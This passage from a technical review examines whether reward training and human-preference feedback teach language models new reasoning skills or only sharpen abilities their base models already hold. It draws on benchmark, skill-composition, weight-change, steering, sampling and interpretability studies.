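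The researchers began with 53,682 mathematics problems from two public collections and discarded those with answers that a program might mark wrongly. Automatic markers make more mistakes than one might expect, and these can make a solvable problem look impossible. Some markers, for example, read only the first boxed number, so they fail a model that writes 20 and then corrects itself to 25. The researchers then kept problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had missed 16 times in a row. To guard against errors in the official answers, they also required at least one of two stronger OpenAI models to reproduce the answer within two attempts.

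After further filtering, 184 problems remained, and each of 21 open models made 1,024 attempts at every problem. At least one model failed on 181 of them, and all 11 base models failed on 41. Three reward-trained models, including the one from *ProRL*, made little progress on the benchmark. Newer Qwen3 models did better, which the researchers attribute to training data that was probably closer to the test problems.

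Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every problem that a trained model solves from its base model's failures as an expansion, which is too generous. After 1,024 failures, the base model's success rate on a problem could still be as high as about one in 340 at the 95% level, so it might solve some of these problems itself in another 1,024 attempts. A fair test would give the base model a new set of attempts alongside the trained one. But the trained models did poorly even with this error in their favour, which strengthens the negative result.

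The benchmark contains only high-school competition mathematics, so it doesn't test *ProRL*'s claims about logic puzzles and other tasks. But the results show that prolonged reward training didn't enable a small model to solve many of the benchmark's hard problems.

### Which differences explain the split?

| Comparison | Starting point | Help besides rewards | Most attempts | Change at that number |
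|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Public models, up to 32 billion parameters | None | 128 to 1,024 | Usually down, sometimes slightly up |
| Bansal and colleagues, rewards only | Early copies of a 1-billion-parameter model | None | 32 | Up |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary rewards | Public models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | None | 256 | Mixed, down 0.5 points on average |
| Cai and colleagues, curriculum | The same models | 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round | 256 | Up 9.8 points on average |
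| Oh and colleagues | Public models, 3 to 35 billion parameters | The developers' full training | 128 | Often down |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how capable the base models are. A weak model that solves few problems even with many attempts has room to improve, as long as it succeeds often enough to earn rewards. A strong model can already solve most of a standard test given enough attempts, so training with rewards can add little and may remove rare solutions. The crossover in Gemma 4 comes earlier as the models get larger, which fits this explanation.

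The number of attempts explains more of the difference between the studies. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the crossings in the other studies came later. If Bansal and colleagues had continued, their curves might have crossed too, so their result does not contradict the finding at 128 or 1,024 attempts. The teacher's solutions probably help explain the curriculum's better average, since they supply successful answers that the model was not finding on its own.

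Longer training is a less convincing explanation. *ProRL* reported gains from it, but in the run by Yue and colleagues, the number of problems the model could solve at all fell steadily from step 150 to step 450. *ProRL* also used more varied tasks and repeatedly reset its reference copy of the model, and either of these could matter more than the number of steps.

The choice of reward algorithm explains very little, since the six that Yue and colleagues compared ended within about three points of each other at 256 attempts. Less varied answers only partly explain why the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. It still solved fewer when the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty worsened the result at 128 attempts.

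Fine-tuning before reward training cannot be the whole explanation either, because the mathematics models in the 2025 comparison had no such fine-tuning and their curves still crossed. Defenders of that explanation can reply that modern base models have often been trained on worked solutions already. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided one large collection of mathematics problems because Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on it. As long as developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can't tell how much of a "base" model's ability came from demonstrations of the skills that the rewards are supposed to teach.

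## Can rewards teach new combinations of old skills?

Undisclosed training data matters less if researchers invent the skills they test. They can make up operations that appear nowhere on the internet and teach them to a model one at a time, without showing it any combinations. If the model can combine two operations only after reward training, it can't have learned the combination from earlier training data. These tasks are much simpler than real mathematics or programming, but researchers know what a model has learned more exactly here than in any other setting.

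### Applying one function after another

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another reverses the string. Applying both in that order turns "tihess" into "sehit".

The researchers taught the functions to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time. They showed the model a function's code, asked it to work out the output for a given string, and kept its correct solutions. Then they fine-tuned the model on those solutions with the code removed, so it had to remember what each function name meant. Training a model on its own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning.

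For the second stage, they split the functions into two sets. The model practised on functions from one set, with a reward only for the correct final string, and the test used combinations of functions from the other set. These are the approximate success rates with one attempt:

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
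| Rewards on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

The model that practised on pairs of functions also improved on longer chains. Its success rate on chains of four rose from 1% to about 15%, and it made some progress on chains of five.

The experiment compares rewards with only one kind of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from its own correct answers. Some of those answers were probably right by accident. About 82% of random six-letter strings have no repeated neighbours, so a model that doesn't remove them will usually still give the right answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the same accidents, but it also makes wrong answers less likely and collects new attempts after every small update. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters, or how well the model would have learned from a teacher's solutions.

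On chains of five functions, the reward-trained model's lead grew from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On one or two functions, its lead shrank with more attempts, as in the natural benchmarks of the previous section. Yuan and colleagues suggest that new skills did not show up on those benchmarks because the base models could already solve most of the problems.

The model's mistakes also changed. Before it was trained with rewards on pairs of functions, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function. Afterwards none did, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

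The researchers then tried the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. Training it with rewards on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although the model was never rewarded for playing Countdown. A model that had practised string combinations without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely.

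Models usually learn to combine skills better by practising combined tasks than by practising each skill separately. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical skills, found that reward-trained models often scored above 69% on two separate skills but still failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

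Some evidence suggests that the same approach works with real mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that a model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. After practising on these pairs, a model with four billion parameters solved 69.4% of problems made from three parts, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reward training. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But these are average success rates over eight attempts, so they can't show whether the models were unable to solve the problems before.

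### Two operations on five digits

Llama could already solve many of the two-function problems if it had enough attempts, so the rewards had successes to work with. Qu looked at what happens when they don't. The task uses the two operations described in the opening section: F rotates a five-digit string one place to the left, and G adds three to the first digit modulo ten, so that 8 becomes 1. Suppose the string is 48271 and the instructions are F, G, F:

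1. F moves the 4 to the end, giving 82714.
2. G changes the 8 to a 1, giving 12714.
3. F moves the 1 to the end, giving 27141.

The order matters, since G, F, F would give 27178. Each problem has two to four operations and uses both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string and the final one, and the model earns a reward only if all are correct.

Qu prepared several versions of each model and gave them all the same reward training. Some versions also learned from worked combinations, which are full solutions to problems that mix F and G. The table gives the share of 150 test problems solved, with the results after rewards averaged over three runs:

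| Model and earlier training | One attempt, before rewards | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, plus 100 worked combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Same, plus 300 worked combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, F and G separately | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |

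Although Qwen3 had mastered both operations, rewards didn't improve its results until it had seen some worked examples that combined them. After 100 of these examples, it solved 18% of the problems within 64 attempts, and rewards raised this to 48%. So rewards on problems the model could sometimes solve also helped it solve others it had failed 64 times in a row. However, there are only 22 possible sequences of operations, so a few hundred examples could have covered all of them with different digits.

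Gemma seems to contradict the pattern, because it learned without any worked combinations. Qu checked the training logs and found that, before the rewards, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a test set of 150 problems has about a 64% chance of containing none that Gemma can solve. Gemma could therefore score zero on the test and still earn rewards in training. Qu found this only after the result, so it explains Gemma's success in hindsight.

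The need for occasional successes may also explain why *Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues. It describes a model that had learned single steps in a form of arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock. Rewards helped the model chain these steps into problems of three to five parts, but only if its fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Its reward problems started at three parts, while those of Yuan and colleagues started at two, where the model was more likely to succeed by itself.

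Ma and Anand (2026) are more pessimistic in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to write programs in a small puzzle language. The models learned to combine operations from a handful of examples that allowed no shortcuts, but not from ten times as many examples that did allow them. Training with rewards preserved this skill but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

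### Diagnosing what a model needs

Qu proposes that developers measure two things before they start reward training: whether the model ever produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each step separately. The results place a model and a problem in one of three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Rewards for correct answers |
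| Composition-limited | Very rare or never seen | Reliable | Worked combinations, easier problems or partial credit; rewards alone if a few successes occur |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or never seen | At least one unreliable | Teaching the missing step before or alongside rewards |

Pass@k measures the reach of complete solutions. Testing the steps requires a correct solution from somewhere else, such as a person or a stronger model. The developer breaks it into steps, gives the model the correct input for each step, and says which operation to perform. If q_j is the model's success rate on step *j*, its coverage of the steps is

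c = min q_j,

the success rate on the weakest step. A model that rotates correctly 99% of the time and adds correctly 60% of the time has a coverage of 60%.

A developer can also test the model by giving it part of the solution. Let H(t) be the chance that the model finishes correctly after seeing the first *t* steps. The difference H(t) − H(0) measures how much the help raises that chance. In the example above, the developer could supply the string 82714 and ask for the remaining G and F. If the model nearly always finishes correctly from there but never succeeds from the beginning, it probably has trouble putting the steps together rather than carrying them out.

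If a model solves whole problems but fails on the separate steps, Qu takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurement. The model may be using a different method, or relying on memory or a shortcut. One of the experiments shows that testing steps separately can mislead. Some versions of the models learned F on its own but saw G only inside 300 worked combinations. Before reward training, they almost never performed G correctly when asked for it alone, even though they already used it correctly in some complete solutions. After reward training, they solved 17% to 40% of the problems on the first attempt.

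Qu acknowledges other weaknesses in the framework. It has no principled threshold for "within reach" or "reliable". The models were small and the task was artificial, and most real problems can be broken into steps in more than one way. Qu also hasn't shown that measuring the steps improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. Gemma and Qwen3 had the same near-perfect scores on F and G, but only Gemma learned to combine them.

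### Practising at the edge of competence

If a model must sometimes succeed to learn from rewards, the choice of practice problems matters a lot. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with models of 100 million parameters that they trained from scratch, so they knew everything the models had read. The training text was artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. They then rewarded different copies for solving problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

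On problems with two to ten operations, rewards improved first-attempt accuracy but never raised the rate of success within 128 attempts. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised that rate on longer problems by up to 42 points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues say the best practice problems are at the model's "edge of competence", meaning that it fails them on one attempt but solves them at least once in many. Much harder practice problems gave it too few successes to learn from.

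The base model could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, so improvement on those may be reweighting. The gains at 15 to 20 operations are better evidence of extension, and they show that rewards on problems a model can sometimes solve can help it solve problems it previously couldn't.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to which combinations a model can learn. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that the models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, unbalanced ones. Expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), stayed difficult even compared with others of the same depth.

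Zhang and colleagues also changed the story around the arithmetic, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. They trained base models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only on two-operation problems in another. The models could then learn from rewards to solve long problems in the second setting if that setting had made up at least 1% of their earlier training data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less. That 1% is still about 100 million of the ten billion tokens.

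### Sudden success after a long plateau

When a model has no successes, partial credit may produce the first ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a set of programming tasks called DELTA. Some of the tasks come from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a written programming language for the game and explained it in the prompt. No model could have seen this language in training.

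The researchers focused on programs that accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain colour pattern. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. Rewarding only programs that passed every test had no effect, because none passed. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. The model began to improve but soon stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

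Sun and colleagues then switched back to the stricter reward. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test problems. They call this "grokking", a term for when a network suddenly generalises after a long period without visible progress.

The learning may have been gradual. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 350 successes over the plateau. Success on a long task can also rise sharply while accuracy on each step improves slowly. If a solution needs 20 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives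 a similar mathematical account, in which practice on shorter problems keeps improving a network's internal features while its success on longer ones still appears to be zero.

Partial credit did not work on a harder family of Manufactoria problems. The share of tests passed rose a little, but no program passed them all. Practice on easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if those problems resembled the target. Problems about matching colour patterns prepared the model well, while equally difficult ones that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

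Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with rewards on separate features such as gravity and moving boxes. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. This goes against the finding that practising skills separately rarely teaches a model to combine them. According to the researchers, this is because a programmer can often combine two features by merging their code, without any new idea. On problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path exactly, the model still scored near zero.

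### The coverage wall

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, found a similar limit in ordinary mathematics. They used rewards to train Qwen2.5 models of up to seven billion parameters on the MATH problems, and tested them with 64 attempts per problem at a range of temperatures. The training made correct answers more frequent and less sensitive to temperature. But compared with the original model, the trained model solved only two new problems in a sample of the training set and none in the test set, a limit the researchers call a "coverage wall".

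They define the wall by what a model could solve with unlimited attempts, but like strict support, this definition rules out almost nothing. They measured the wall at only 64 attempts, and more attempts might have moved it.

To find the cause, Qin and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Another language model checked whether each attempt included the necessary steps and whether it performed them correctly. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, and rewards mainly helped the models make fewer mistakes in following their plans. The researchers blame the wall on weak planning. They may be right, but good average planning scores don't show what went wrong on the few problems that no attempt solved.

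They also built an artificial task in which a model had to work out a hidden sequence of actions and then apply it. Here rewards did increase the number of problems solved within 128 attempts, though only slightly at first. The gain grew when the researchers removed misleading hints from the data, reduced the number of possible actions, or gave the model four times as many practice problems. The limit therefore depends partly on the task and the training data.

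### Does a new combination count as extension?

By the definition based on effective support, learning to combine old skills does extend what a model can do. On chains of five functions, rewards enabled Llama to solve many problems that it had failed about a thousand times. It could not have memorised the answers, because 25 functions allow almost ten million different chains of five, and the test used functions that were absent from the reward problems. Yuan and colleagues go further and call the ability to combine functions a new skill, arguing that people also acquire skills by combining simpler ones. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a new theorem from familiar axioms adds to what is known.

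A sceptic can answer that the rewards never taught a model an operation it lacked. Llama could not play Countdown until it had learned the basics separately, and Qu's models made no progress when they had learned only F. On this view, rewards teach a model to use its skills in a new order, but what it can eventually do depends on the skills it started with.

There is also a more specific objection, that the rewards may have restored a general ability suppressed by earlier fine-tuning rather than taught a new skill. Llama's original training data almost certainly included a lot of ordinary code in which one function acts on the output of another. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 solutions to problems with a single function, after which it usually ignored the combination. Qwen3 needed only 300 worked examples to go from 0% to 75% success, which would fit the same explanation.

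Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training their models from scratch, but those models had already seen chains of up to ten operations, so the rewards lengthened the chains and didn't have to teach combination from nothing. There is good evidence, at least in simple tasks, that rewards can make new combinations possible, but much weaker evidence that they create the ability to combine. A useful check would be to give Llama nested functions with their code visible, before and after the single-function training. If it could follow them before but not after, the rewards probably restored an ability it had lost.

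## Does feedback change what a model represents internally?

If Llama could already nest functions before its reward training, the network should have contained some trace of that ability while the model was still failing. To find it, researchers have to examine the network's internals.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. When the network processes a text, the weights produce activations, temporary numbers that change with every token. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in these activations. For example, the further the activations point in one direction, the more strongly they represent a comment as rude. To find out whether feedback changed a network internally, researchers can compare the weights before and after training on feedback, or search for features that only the trained model has. They can also steer the base model, which means pushing its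 activations in chosen directions, to see whether it then behaves like the trained model.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) presents the best-known version of the idea that later training adds little. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities from its first training on text. Alignment, the later training that turns the model into a helpful assistant, mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a few examples should be enough for alignment. To test this, the researchers collected just 1,000 prompts and answers, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand.

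Success with few examples doesn't prove the hypothesis, because those examples can still teach the model something new. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related objection that the early studies showed that superficial methods work to some degree but didn't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters relied on different kinds of evidence, such as small datasets, small weight changes or clever prompts. The paper measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance using the model. After further training, a much shorter program reaches the same performance. On this measure, an ability can be present in the base model and still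 take a lot of information to bring out, much as an answer can be within strict support but outside effective support.

### Preference training and toxicity

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, before and after it was trained to avoid toxic language. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. Training on 24,576 pairs reduced the average toxicity of the model's replies to provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

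The researchers had already found 128 neurons whose output pushed the model towards insults and swear words. DPO barely changed those outputs, but it made many tiny weight changes across the network, which shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons fired less often. The researchers could bring back the toxic behaviour by activating those neurons again.

That account turned out to be incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, the team set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to the average activity they had after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across the other neurons, including some that pushed against toxicity.

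The corrected account still supports reuse. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find a direction for toxicity in each model, then adjusted the neurons according to how they aligned with it. With suitable settings, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though another measure of text quality got slightly worse. The method used no activations from the DPO-trained models, so it could not have relied on anything DPO had added. But the original models could already write polite text, so this is a weak test of whether feedback can teach a new ability.

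### How much do the weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of publicly released models before and after different stages of training. Reinforcement learning, in which they included preference methods such as DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

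Part of this pattern comes from rounding. Developers usually store these weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), about 99% of the weights received a non-zero training signal at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same. A weight of 0.01 must move by roughly 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, and a typical reinforcement learning step moves it by only about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training at full precision eliminated the sparsity.

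Rounding may not explain where the visible changes occur. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reward training tends to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to the main structure of each layer, and argues that low precision makes this bias easier to see but does not cause it. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that different reward-trained models do not move their weights in a shared direction, which is compatible with this overlap because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

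DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reward directly from a base model, differs from that base in only 14% of its weights, but that is still about 94 billion of 671 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of such changes, which is the number of independent directions they span, and found it was over 99% of the maximum in the four models they checked.

A change to one weight can also be enough to produce a new function. Take a tiny network that receives two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and computes two internal values:

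a = max(0, x + y) and b = max(0, x + y − 1).

Suppose a network with two binary inputs has two internal features: a, the number of inputs that are 1, and b, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the output is a − b, it equals 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Changing a single weight so that the output is a − 2b makes it equal 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The network now uses the same two features to compute a different function. So neither the size of a weight change nor the reuse of old features shows whether a model has learned something new.

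### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild trained models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

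They then ran both models together. Where the two agreed on the next token, the program simply wrote it. Where they disagreed, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the program steered the base model with the matching vector. These are some of the results on MATH500, as percentages of problems solved:

| Base model | Later training | Base alone | Base with steering | Trained model | Share of the gain recovered |
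|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rewards | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rewards | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Rewards | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered on average about 76% of the gain from reward training but only 11% of the gain from distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while training on a teacher's solutions adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could also mean their steering vectors failed to capture what the distilled models learned.

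Steering recovered 76% of the gain on average, but only about half for the larger reward-trained models on the two harder tests. The base scores are also suspicious, because the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Perhaps the larger model had trouble with the prompt or the answer format. If so, some of the recovered gain comes from fixing that problem.

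A more serious concern is that the steered model gets help from the trained one. The researchers fitted the vectors by making the base model predict the trained model's next token, and the trained model runs throughout the test. Both the vectors and the decisions about when to use them may therefore supply what training added. Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few vectors, applied to about 5% to 12% of tokens, can't contain enough information to produce correct answers. But each choice among 15 vectors can convey nearly four bits, so steering 120 tokens in a 1,000-token solution could convey over 400 bits, far more than most final answers contain. Nothing suggests that the vectors do pass on answers, but their small number doesn't rule it out.

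The details of the steering matter. In control experiments, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested when categories were chosen at random, and random vectors made the base model worse than it was without steering. The results are good evidence that a base model can carry out many reasoning steps when something else selects them. Selecting the right steps may still be a new ability. In Qu's experiment, for example, Qwen3-1.7B could carry out both operations on five-digit strings but could not combine them until it was given worked examples of combining them.

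In 2025, Jake Ward and colleagues found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B that made a distilled version of the model backtrack in its reasoning. The same direction did not make the base model backtrack. Distillation seems to have connected a feature the base model already had to a new behaviour.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Researchers can use only the base model's own probabilities, without help from a trained model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each whole answer to a power α greater than 1, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This "power distribution" shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

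Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can begin its answer in two ways. The first leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and the second leads to three solutions with probabilities of 20% each. With α set to 4, sampling from the power distribution produces the first beginning 84% of the time, because the most likely complete solution starts that way. Sampling at the matching temperature produces it only 16% of the time, because the second beginning is more likely overall.

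Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution. Their program generates part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to the model's probabilities for both versions. In tests on three models, this method came close to GRPO's results on MATH500 and beat them on HumanEval, a programming test, without any training or outside feedback.

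*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* connects this method to reward training. If the reward is the log of the model's own probability for an answer, the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

q*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(log p(y) / β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β).

Setting β to one third gives α = 4. A model rewarded only for being confident would therefore reach the power distribution. This works when the model's most likely answers are right. If a wrong answer has a probability of 20% and the right one 10%, setting α to 4 makes the wrong answer 16 times as likely as the right one, up from twice as likely. A reward for correctness would instead make the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one.

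*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) presents the early results as strong support for the view that reasoning abilities attributed to reward training are mostly latent in the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later found that power sampling helps on MATH-500 but recovers much less of the gain from reward training on the harder AIME problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.75% of problems with power sampling and 13.33% by always taking the most likely token. Across two models and two years of AIME, the reward-trained models scored about 5 to 14 points higher than power sampling. The base models made similar gains when the trained model's choices replaced theirs at a small fraction of positions. The base model could therefore produce most of the text, but a few choices had to come from the trained model.

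In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the sampling programs don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computing. Drawing several answers and choosing the best with a suitable score gave much the same benefit. Training models to match the power distribution more closely gave inconsistent gains. These results suggest that the benefit comes from selecting answers to which the base model already gives high probability. Such selection can't account for the gains from rewards on AIME.

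### Looking for new features

The most direct test is to look for features that appear only after training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a crosscoder, a network that learns one list of features for two or more models. For each feature, it learns how strongly that feature contributes to each model's activations. With two models, the share belonging to the trained one is

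(strength in the trained model) / (strength in the base model + strength in the trained model).

A share near one half means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means that only the trained model does.

The researchers trained copies of each base model on the same mathematics data, using rewards for some copies and worked solutions for others. In both cases, the base model and its trained copy shared most features. Training on worked solutions produced many features found almost entirely in the trained copy, while training with rewards produced very few. This pattern held for two Qwen models and a Llama model.

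Shi, Han and colleagues then looked at questions that only the reward-trained model had answered correctly. They identified 50 features in one Qwen model and 16 in the other that, after training, were more active on these questions across five non-mathematical tests. Strengthening these features in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of the answers, depending on the model and test. This suggests the base models already had much of what they needed to answer these questions.

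However, the base models had failed all of these questions by definition, so any disturbance could only improve their scores. On a four-option question, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The most useful control would be to strengthen random features by the same amount. Some gains may also come from better handling of the answer format. Before training, the smaller Qwen model scored 20.1% on a commonsense test with five options, which is no better than guessing.

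Evidence that training creates new features comes mostly from distillation. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reports features found only in a reasoning model that make it more or less likely to write "wait", a word that often comes before a change of approach. Steering some of these features made the model reason for longer or finish sooner. But that model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of rewards alone. The paper also identified the features with a crosscoder, a tool for comparing features between models, and Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that a common way of training crosscoders can make shared features look unique to one model.

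Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the stronger claim that further training produces new attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. The heads existed before this training, so "new" means that they became important to the model's output. Supervised fine-tuning made many heads important, and most of them stayed important. With GRPO, a few heads became important and then faded as the reward rose and fell. The researchers conclude that GRPO mainly improves the use of existing pathways.

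Tests of what the heads do gave mixed results. Switching off the new heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Doing the same in a model with 7 billion parameters raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The method for finding the heads also compared openings typical of each model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine", so some of the heads may help produce a style of writing and have little to do with solving the problem.

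The evidence that rewards create new internal features is weaker than the evidence that they change how a model uses the features it already has. But the studies of features, steering and attention heads mostly used ordinary mathematics problems, many of which base models can already solve. None of these studies examined a model that had learned from rewards to do something it had almost never done before, such as writing working Manufactoria programs. New features would be more likely to appear in such a model.

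## Can human judgements produce behaviour nobody demonstrated?

The clearest case of an agent learning something it had practically never done is a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught to do backflips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Nobody showed it a backflip or wrote a formula for one. The researchers watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one each time. After about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright.

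### The backflip

At the start, an untrained network controls the robot's joints, so it moves at random. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The robot moves around in the simulator, and the program cuts its movements into clips of about 1.5 seconds.
2. A person compares two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says they can't tell.
3. The reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's behaviour to earn more predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplies the next clips.

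The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If one clip scores two points higher than another, people should choose it 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to about 84%.

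A choice between two clips contains no instructions for bending a joint, so the robot had to find the movements by trial and error in the simulator. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while 900 pairs of clips add up to only 45 minutes. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a backflip too, though a less elegant one. So the robot could find the movement by exploring the simulator without any human comparisons, as long as something else guided the exploration.

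Comparisons could do this from a random start because they can rank two failures. A robot that tips slightly backwards is closer to a backflip than one that falls on its front, but a right-or-wrong mark would give both zero. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the game's own score had trouble learning because random driving rarely overtakes another car. Human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better. People can evidently train an agent to do things they cannot do well themselves. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes its eventual results as superhuman, although raters were asked to play each game for only five minutes beforehand.

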